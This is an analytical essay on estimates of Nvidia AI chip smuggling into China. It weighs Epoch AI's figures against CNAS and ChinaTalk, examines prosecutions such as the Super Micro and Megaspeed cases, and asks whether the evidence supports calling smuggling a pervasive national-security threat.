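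The prosecutors' allegation falls between the two figures. In a passage Epoch AI quotes, they say that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China. Half of $2.5 billion would be about 70,000 H100 equivalents.

If the allegations are true, the four cases add up to between 20,000 and 84,000 chips, which is about the low end of Moolenaar's range, "tens of thousands". A total of several hundred thousand would require other cases or undetected smuggling.

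### Counting dealers inside China

Journalists have been able to interview dealers in export-controlled chips because selling the chips is legal in China and the dealers want customers to find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The next month the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. One of the sellers said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

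Epoch AI estimated the total by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, a method CNAS had used. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of about 75 dealers and roughly 1,600 chips each give a total of nearly 120,000. Epoch AI also assumed that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and that companies arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 145,000.

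This result deserves little confidence because the ranges are so wide. Thirty-eight small dealers would sell fewer than 8,000 chips, while 150 of the largest would sell 1.8 million. A few very large dealers can also sell more chips than dozens of ordinary ones, which raises Epoch AI's actual estimate.

The best evidence that such dealers exist comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in about three months. That period began in April, when the US government stopped H20 sales, giving Chinese companies another reason to buy smuggled chips. The B200 was the most popular model and the easiest to find. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million worth.

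Epoch AI converted the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents. Some of these may be chips that prosecutors say Company-1 diverted, since the $510 million batch allegedly left between late April and mid-May. At 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, that batch alone would have sold for between $765 million and just over $1 billion. Dealers were also selling Dell and Asus machines, so that batch cannot have been the only source. Epoch AI notes the possible overlap and does not add the two figures, since the total could count some chips twice.

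There is much less evidence from the companies that use the chips. In December 2025 The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips. According to the House Select Committee on China, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips, and expected the company to remove technical signs of which chips it had used. Several thousand chips is a lot for one customer, but one company's use is little help in estimating the national total.

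### Adding the smuggling that nobody saw

Epoch AI made two adjustments to the count of 282,000 H100e to estimate all smuggling. The count may be too high because some allegations are false or exaggerated, but it also leaves out smuggling that neither prosecutors nor journalists have discovered. If a quarter of all smuggling has been discovered (a detection rate of 25%), the true total is four times the known amount.

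Epoch AI assumes that about 80 per cent of the reported volume is accurate, which reduces 282,000 to about 226,000. That figure can then be divided by the detection rate.

| Starting count | 80% detected | 25% detected | 10% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Epoch AI's cases: 282,000 H100e | 282,000 | 900,000 | 2.3 million |
| Without Megaspeed: 171,000 | 171,000 | 550,000 | 1.4 million |
| Without Megaspeed, and with Super Micro at $510 million: 59,000 | 59,000 | 190,000 | 470,000 |

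In the first row, the total is eight times as large at the lowest detection rate as at the highest, although the evidence is the same. At 80 per cent detection, the result matches the original count only because the two adjustments cancel out.

Epoch AI's own median for the diversion estimate is about 530,000, well below the 900,000 in the table, mainly because it did not assume that every chip in the two largest cases went to China. For the amount that did, it used ranges of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for Super Micro and zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. At the midpoints of those ranges, the starting count falls from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the result at 25 per cent detection falls to about 610,000. The rest of the difference probably comes from uncertainty about the smaller cases and the way the ranges combine.

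Epoch AI combined the uncertain numbers using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each one, works out the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and 90 per cent of the results fall within the stated interval.

| Epoch AI's estimate, through 2025 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | About 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
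| Resale | About 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | About 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is surprisingly high, because Epoch AI gave the diversion estimate more weight, which would be expected to put the result below the midpoint of 615,000. The median is higher than expected because Epoch AI averaged individual results from the two simulations. Both simulations have a few extremely high values, and one from either simulation pulls the average up.

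Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than either of the original lower limits. That makes sense if the two estimates have unrelated errors, which tend to cancel out. But both rely partly on the same press investigations, and three of the same brokers appear in both estimates. If those reports are exaggerated, both estimates are too high. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval, especially at the low end.

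### The detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Measuring it would require knowing how many chips were smuggled in total, which Epoch AI is trying to find. Epoch AI instead used detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because catching one chip smuggler can expose years of earlier sales through bank records, invoices and messages.

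The argument about records is sound, since Hsu's case exposed orders going back to his first purchase and C4ADS could search customs data from years before. But BIS has published no random sample of AI servers that could be used to estimate how much smuggling it misses. A tax authority can make that kind of estimate for evasion by auditing a random sample of returns.

Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for the rate: 10 to 80 per cent in the main text, and 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 in a footnote. The model probably used the footnote's range. Epoch AI uses a lognormal distribution for other uncertain quantities, and the median of that distribution is the square root of the product of its limits. This gives 24.5 for a range of 10 to 60, but about 28 for 10 to 80. The difference matters mostly at the low end of the chip estimates, where a maximum rate of 60 per cent would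 raise the smallest figure in the first row of the table above from 282,000 to about 376,000.

A bigger problem is applying one discovery rate to every case. At a rate of 25 per cent, finding one Company-1 implies that nobody has noticed about three more buyers of that size, or an equivalent amount of smaller trade. A buyer of $2.5 billion worth of servers is harder to hide than a dealer with a few dozen chips. If investigators and journalists had discovered 60 per cent of the volume in schemes as large as the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, but only 10 per cent in the rest, the total would be about 580,000 H100e instead of 900,000. These rates are invented to show how much the total can change even if everyone accepts the same allegations.

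On the other hand, investigators know about some cases that are still secret. Epoch AI notes that BIS placed a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment made the allegations public. An estimate made between those two events would have left out the largest case.

### How much depends on Megaspeed

The Megaspeed entry is the weakest of the large ones, because Nvidia says it has since located substantially all of the missing chips. Epoch AI allowed that none may have gone to China, but its headline figure of nearly 300,000 H100e still includes all 50,000 chips.

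The estimate takes a fifth off the count for error and assumes a detection rate of 25 per cent, so each H100e in the count adds 3.2 to the total. Megaspeed's 111,000 H100e therefore account for about 355,000 of the 900,000. If those chips never went to China, the estimate should fall by the full 355,000, unless there is a separate reason to think the detection rate was below 25 per cent.

The Super Micro and Megaspeed entries may also count some of the same servers. In April Epoch AI wrote that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different companies, and that Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia directly and from the server maker Aivres. If so, the two entries covered different machines. But in the December 2026 indictment, the Justice Department alleges that the Super Micro defendants were also diverting servers for Megaspeed and its customers.

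A server would be counted twice only if Company-1 bought it from Super Micro and customs recorded it as a Megaspeed import. Nothing published about the indictment describes such a server. The alleged orders for Megaspeed went through other companies, so those servers may appear in neither entry, which would make the count too low.

The one order with a published size was for more than 1,000 servers, which would be about 8,000 GPUs at eight per server. Those would equal 8,000 H100 equivalents if they were H100s and 20,000 if they were B200s, at most about 7 per cent of Epoch AI's count. The total that reached China depends far more on whether the 50,000 missing chips left Southeast Asia.

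### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two other public estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but well within its interval. CNAS estimated 2024 smuggling by simulating two methods. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, real cloud companies buy large quantities directly from manufacturers and send on a portion. The second resembles what investigators suspect Megaspeed of doing, though CNAS published its model months before Nvidia's audit.

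CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS acknowledges that this evidence is weak. Several sellers may advertise the same stock, and a dealer can list chips before obtaining any.

In ChinaTalk, Zakaria took CNAS's figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. His median for 2025 was 240,000 H100 equivalents before the Super Micro indictment of March 2026. After the indictment, he raised the minimum amount of smuggling in his model, so this one unproved case increased the median by 30 per cent, to 312,000. Epoch AI dates the result to April 2025, but the year must be a mistake, since Zakaria discusses the indictment.

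| Median estimate | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, total | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's total is about 23 per cent higher when measured in number of chips, but 47 per cent higher in H100e. Most of the difference therefore comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s in 2024 and more Blackwell chips in 2025.

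In ChinaTalk's total, Zakaria also counted each of the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as a full H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were A100s. Because of that assumption, Epoch AI's comparison gives only 103,000 H100e for that year. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

The three estimates agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's total includes CNAS's result, and Epoch AI says CNAS's work strongly inspired its resale model. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical dealer sells, Epoch AI's resale estimate probably has the same error.

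They also disagree on smuggling's share of China's computing capacity, partly because they define that capacity differently. Epoch AI's "a third" refers to chips physically in China. ChinaTalk puts smuggling at about a quarter on that basis, and at 16 per cent once the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are included. Oddly, it also estimated that China had smuggled in about as much foreign computing capacity as it had bought legally, roughly 450,000 to 460,000 H100e each. Zakaria's partial explanation is that China had less time to buy chips legally than to smuggle in more powerful ones, and that demand for AI chips was still low in 2020, when the A100 came out.

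In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tried to check the national total of 2.8 million H100e by estimating how much capacity Chinese AI companies need for their work. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, but called this method less precise than counting chips. The match is weak evidence about the amount of smuggling, because the estimate for rented capacity alone runs from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. If smuggling were zero or twice ChinaTalk's figure, a different assumption about rentals would still bring the total to 2.8 million.

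A ChinaTalk reader pointed to an official Chinese figure of 1.59 million petaflops of computing power at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the government measured 16-bit calculations, or half as many if it measured 8-bit ones. The larger number is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100 equivalents for chips inside China, but it is unclear whether the government counted smuggled chips.

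### Newer evidence from trade data

All these totals stop at the end of 2025. *Geopolitics of AI* summarises Epoch AI's later work based on customs data, but the October 2026 results do not separate out smuggling. They put China's share of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide since 2022 at about 10 per cent, including chips made in China. This is compatible with Epoch AI's April figures, which imply a share of 8 or 9 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's separate database of chip owners cannot serve as a check, because it has included the smuggling estimate since 30 April.

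A September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI is more useful because it needs no detection rate. It compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference well, because someone sending restricted servers out of Malaysia has a reason to hide the destination, while the buyer in China has much less reason to hide the purchase from Chinese customs.

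If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100e at the prices and chip mix in Epoch AI's Super Micro entry, or about 140,000 at the black-market prices implied by the Financial Times report. C4ADS found only $13.4 million worth of openly described shipments.

Some of the gap could have causes other than smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods pass through a free-trade zone or a third port. Not every server contains restricted chips, either. The $3.2 billion can't simply be added to the earlier count, since both could include any chips that Megaspeed diverted from Malaysia. But the $3.2 billion would leave out servers that went to China directly from Thailand, which could include many of the servers in the largest alleged case if Bloomberg is right about Company-1.

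## Whether the cases show a pervasive threat

Moolenaar called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement" and pointed to some cases, but he did not explain how the cases support the claim. Set out in premises, the argument would be:

1. Several separate groups have smuggled AI chips to China.
2. They delivered a substantial number of chips.
3. The known cases are only a fraction of the trade.
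4. The chips add to China's military power or its ability to develop AI.

Therefore, smuggling is a pervasive threat.

The first three premises are about how widespread smuggling is, and the fourth is about why it would be a threat. Read literally, Moolenaar's phrase might not need the fourth, because a crime can threaten law enforcement just by giving investigators more work than they can handle. But he evidently meant a threat to national security too, since he also said the rings "sought to arm China" and that AI was already changing how the United States fights wars.

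### Three meanings of "pervasive"

Smuggling could be called pervasive if many people do it, if it moves a large volume of chips, or if it can happen at many points in the supply chain. One of these can be true without the others. A single insider at a manufacturer could help divert a billion dollars' worth of servers, while a hundred travellers carrying one GPU each in their luggage would hardly change China's computing capacity.

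| Case | Meaning it best supports | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Large volume | At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China | No trial yet |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Many points in the supply chain | Hsu lied to a supplier; others allegedly disguised goods in warehouses and on export papers | About $50 million worth got through |
| ALX Solutions | Many actors | A company with three known employees allegedly exported chips for almost three years | Number of chips unknown |
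| Janford Realtor | Many points in the supply chain | A licensed Nvidia distributor allegedly supplied the ring | Only 400 A100s allegedly arrived |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Many actors | Three men allegedly tried to enter the business using the names of Thai companies | Nothing arrived |

The ALX and Thailand cases provide little evidence about volume, but they suggest that a few people can set up a smuggling business. The evidence for large volume comes almost entirely from the Super Micro case, since the chips that allegedly got through in the other cases are equivalent to only about 3,500 H100s.

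The supply-chain meaning of "pervasive" has the broadest support. Between them, the cases include lies or alleged lies to sellers, false labels in a warehouse, false customs declarations, and replicas laid out for inspectors. Fixing only one of these weaknesses would leave the others open.

### Separate groups, or one "systemic" effort?

Guilty pleas in two cases with no known connection are the best evidence that separate groups exist. Hsu pleaded guilty in Texas to smuggling, and Willy Sun pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to violate export controls. But two groups are not "several". The other three cases are unproved, and one of them involved no deliveries. Journalists have also found dozens of dealers openly selling restricted chips in China, but those dealers may not be involved in smuggling them in.

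At the April hearing, Alperovitch made the stronger claim that the cases showed "a systemic, well-resourced effort" to divert American AI technology. Payments in the Texas and Thailand cases alone came to more than $70 million, which supports "well-resourced".

"Systemic" is harder to support if it means that somebody coordinates the smuggling. One of Alperovitch's four examples is the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, whom nobody accused of moving chips. Demand from Chinese companies with money and too few chips could explain the other three without any direction from Beijing. The evidence better fits a weaker reading, that the chip shortage and gaps in the rules keep producing new smugglers.

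Some reporting suggests a state connection. According to Oreskovic, The New York Times reported on 8 December, citing US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. But this contact does not show that the agency ordered or paid for any shipment. The House Select Committee on China urged American enforcers to treat smuggling as "organized, persistent, and strategic", but it did not identify an organiser.

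### Nvidia's position on whether chips arrived

Nvidia has moved towards accepting that chips reached China. In August 2025 its spokesperson told the BBC that smuggling was "a nonstarter". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang once said he was certain nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China.

On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned Huang for 11 hours behind closed doors. In his prepared statement, he said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge" (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*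 (2026), says that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. It also says he refused to say whether he stood by his earlier denials.

Two days later he publicly told senators that he believed smuggling was happening. According to Mollman, he still defended his earlier statements, saying "It was not a lie", because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

Huang testified that the chips probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". Most of the alleged smugglers were closer to Nvidia than that. Hsu bought from Lenovo and Company-1 bought from Super Micro, both of which Nvidia supplied, so each was a customer's customer. Prosecutors also say that a co-founder of Super Micro, a direct customer, helped arrange the diversion. Huang seems to have had that case in mind when he told senators about employees of a computer maker who diverted systems. He said Nvidia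 had worked with law enforcement before the indictment, according to Focal News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Admits Chip Systems Smuggled to China* (2026).

Nvidia's distance from the smugglers helps its legal position, because the company is less likely to have known about the smuggling. But that distance also supports the claim that smuggling is pervasive, in the sense that it runs through the supply chain, because every extra sale between Nvidia and the final user gives someone another opportunity to lie. Huang told the senators that "along the path, there are sources of leakages."

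A sceptic could still object that courts have established very little about deliveries. Apart from the figure in Hsu's plea deal, the numbers come from allegations and estimates. Huang's admission supports the claim that some chips arrived, but he did not say how many.

### What the known cases leave out

Smugglers hide what they do, so the known cases are almost certainly not all of them. C4ADS found restricted chips in ordinary procurement and trade records, and argued that this suggests a larger problem than the documents show. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade also suggests large shipments that have not been prosecuted.

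The best objection is that nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Prosecutions could be increasing because there is more smuggling or because investigators are getting better at finding it. If investigators are getting better, the undetected share may be shrinking even as the number of cases grows.

The House Select Committee on China said that the recent cases "show the increased scale" of smuggling. The alleged schemes in the five US cases began between 2022 and 2024. The cases all became public within eight months, but that timing reflects when investigators were ready to bring charges, rather than a surge in smuggling. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December that the government had been investigating the Super Micro case for more than a year. The size of the cases supports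 the committee's claim better than their timing, because the largest alleged diversion took place in spring 2025, after most of the others had started.

Chips can also get through after officials become suspicious. The government blacklisted Megaspeed 18 months after investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. Nvidia said it had stopped selling to Megaspeed voluntarily, without receiving an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a seller that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Gioino reported that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, had asked the Commerce Department for a list of all such letters since January 2025. The list could show how often officials suspected a customer and warned the seller.

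### Who used the chips

The case for calling smuggling a threat depends on who received the chips and what they did with them, and there is little evidence on either.

| User | Allegation or evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of Megaspeed with military ties | Prosecutors say Liaw, Chang and Shao diverted servers to China on their behalf | Charged against the three men, not proved; Megaspeed denies smuggling |
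| Chinese universities and research institutes | Contracts for at least 56 restricted chips | Documented purchases; smuggling not established |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Several H200s | Reported; China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the details |
| DeepSeek | Several thousand Blackwell chips | Reported, partly from an unnamed US official; no charges known |

The most serious allegation comes from the December indictment in the Super Micro case. Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, said the defendants had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, "including those with ties to the Chinese military". If prosecutors prove this, it will be strong evidence for the fourth premise. But a customer with such "ties" could be designing missiles or selling office software to an army hospital, and the statement does not describe what anyone used the servers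 for.

Alperovitch thinks such distinctions have little value because Chinese law can compel any company to help the military and intelligence services. He also said the Defense Department had designated Tencent a "Military End User", but the document he cited is the department's list of Chinese military companies. BIS keeps a separate list of military end users for export control.

His legal argument complicates Moolenaar's claim because it also covers chips sold legally. If every chip a Chinese company holds is potentially a military chip, so are the H200s that Tencent bought with the US government's permission. Alperovitch accepts this and wants the US to refuse all licences for advanced chips. Anyone who supports the licensed sales needs a different reason to worry about smuggling, such as who the buyer is or how powerful the chip is.

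The C4ADS contracts, which cover 56 chips, are better evidence about who uses the chips because they name the institutions. Most of these institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips cost about $30,000 each on average and would fill seven ordinary AI servers. That is far too few to train a leading language model, but a weapons laboratory could use them, for example, to train software to recognise targets in satellite images. A small amount of smuggling can therefore be a military threat, although some of these chips may have been old stock rather than smuggled.

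The same possibility arises from reports in November 2026 that Northwestern Polytechnical University, known for its aerospace and defence research, had bought several H200s. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reported that when a journalist asked about these reports, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said, "I am not aware of the specific situation."

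Statements about what China's military wants are weaker evidence still. Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, then the nominee to lead the National Security Agency, testified that China was seeking advanced chips to speed up work on AI-enhanced weapons, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The quoted passage describes a motive but identifies no chips that reached a weapons programme. Nvidia has argued the opposite in its applications for export licences. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told senators that the company considered the Chinese military unlikely to depend on American technology. A military planner would have good reason to avoid a foreign supplier for equipment needed in a war, but less reason to avoid one for research. Huang also told the House that he was not aware the Chinese military used Nvidia chips, but this is weak evidence that it did not, since he repeatedly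 said he was unfamiliar with military uses of his products.

The best evidence about AI capability involves DeepSeek. A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that the company's Blackwell chips were "likely clustered" at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and in April Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for the site. The official's remark makes the original press report more credible, but the official said only "likely" and gave no public evidence. The day after the Reuters report, Representative Bill Huizenga presented the story to his subcommittee as proof of theft, citing Reuters as reporting that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on illegally smuggled Blackwells.

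If the reports are right, one of China's leading AI companies relied on chips it could not lawfully have brought into the country. A few thousand chips would be a tiny part of China's total but could matter a great deal to one company developing one model. Moolenaar and Alperovitch both quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the chip embargo was a bigger problem than money. The remark supports the view that more chips would help, but it does not show how much of the company's progress came from smuggled ones.

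### Lawful purchases and chips rented abroad

Even if smuggled chips help China, other sources may help it more. In its own report, the committee found that China "lawfully procures large volumes" of advanced chips and that Chinese companies get around the controls by using chips in foreign data centres. According to the committee, the companies train their most advanced models abroad on American chips and use Chinese chips mainly for less demanding work.

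The committee also lists what China needs to maintain a competitive AI industry: imported chipmaking equipment, restricted American chips used through foreign cloud services, imported high-bandwidth memory, and capabilities copied from American AI models. Smuggled chips are not on the list. The omission may be accidental, since the report has a section on smuggling, but it is strange if smuggling is as important as Moolenaar's opening sentence implies.

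Lawful purchases turned out to be a smaller source of chips for China, relative to smuggling, than the committee expected in April, because few of the 400,000 H200s it mentioned are known to have arrived. The committee's other examples of chips China could buy, the L20 and L2, had sold in relatively small numbers. China legally bought more American computing power in earlier years, and ChinaTalk estimates that this total was about equal to the amount smuggled.

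Chinese companies appear to get more computing capacity from renting chips abroad than from smuggling. The 36,000 B200s reportedly intended for ByteDance in Malaysia have roughly the computing capacity of 90,000 H100s. That is almost three times the total for the prosecuted cases if Super Micro's alleged diversion is counted at $510 million. ChinaTalk's lowest estimate of the total capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is also higher than its central estimate of smuggled capacity.

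Smuggling could still be the more serious problem for some purposes. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer, whereas an American seller can't take back a server that is already in Inner Mongolia. A weapons laboratory would be reluctant to put secret work on a foreign company's computers. Companies can rent Blackwell chips abroad, but no licence allows them to bring the chips into China.

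The two channels may also compete for the same customers. The American rule of November 2026 restricts rentals, and companies that lose access to chips in Malaysia may try to smuggle them instead. Moolenaar himself wrote, in a text published by the House Select Committee on China, that export controls had been "highly effective" and were forcing China into "increasingly desperate illicit procurement". On that view, some smuggling is a sign that the controls work, because buyers who could get chips easily would not need smugglers. The committee's April report also calls the growing number of thefts a sign of Chinese desperation, but adds that it is a sign "that deterrence is failing". Both can be true, because controls can make chips scarce enough to be worth smuggling while penalties remain too weak to discourage the smugglers.

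### Other views of the danger

No witness whose remarks from the hearing were published treated smuggling as the only danger. When Representative Ro Khanna asked whether copying American AI models was the main threat, the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan called it a major issue and said access to computing power was "up there". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute worried that China could steal the files containing the models themselves. The exchange appears in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026).

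Chan said export controls were "not a panacea" but had "bought us some time", according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that represents American producers. He said China was using that time to build its own chip industry, so the question was how well the United States would use it. Smuggling could therefore be judged by how much sooner it gives Chinese companies computing power they would otherwise have to wait for. A few hundred thousand chips could save them years if Chinese factories remain far behind, but much less if those factories catch up soon. Chan also said China was ahead on energy, which AI data centres need in large amounts.

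The Indiana Democrat André Carson gave an opening statement alongside Moolenaar's (*Transcript of Representative André Carson’s Opening Statement*). He agreed that the government should enforce its export laws, but he was more worried about American policy at home. He said China's easiest route to victory was for Americans to "shoot ourselves in the foot". He cited immigration bans, a $100,000 fee on visas that many AI researchers use, cuts to university research, and a Defense Department dispute that he said could put a leading AI company out of business. He also said that immigrants had founded or co-founded nearly two-thirds of the top American AI companies.

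Carson's argument is compatible with Moolenaar's, since smuggling could be widespread even if bad domestic policy does more damage to the American lead. Carson also gave no estimate for comparing the damage from each. But his point is a good reason not to treat the number of smuggling cases as a measure of the danger to that lead.

The disagreement at the December Senate hearing was mainly about blame. In the opening statements, Scott grouped smuggling with foreign intermediaries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him.

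China's government disputes the legitimacy of the controls. In November 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the latest American chip rule "typical economic coercion" and an abuse of export controls, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). He said it damaged Chinese companies' legitimate rights and that China would take the steps needed to protect them. On 3 December an Agence France-Presse journalist asked about Huang's admission that some chips had gone to China. The ministry's Mao Ning neither confirmed nor denied the diversion, saying that she did not know the details and that China's position on the controls was consistent, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *美议员称黄仁勋承认芯片运往中国，外交部回应* (2026). Selling the chips is legal in China, so the ministry has little reason to call the trade smuggling, even if it knows how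 large the trade is.
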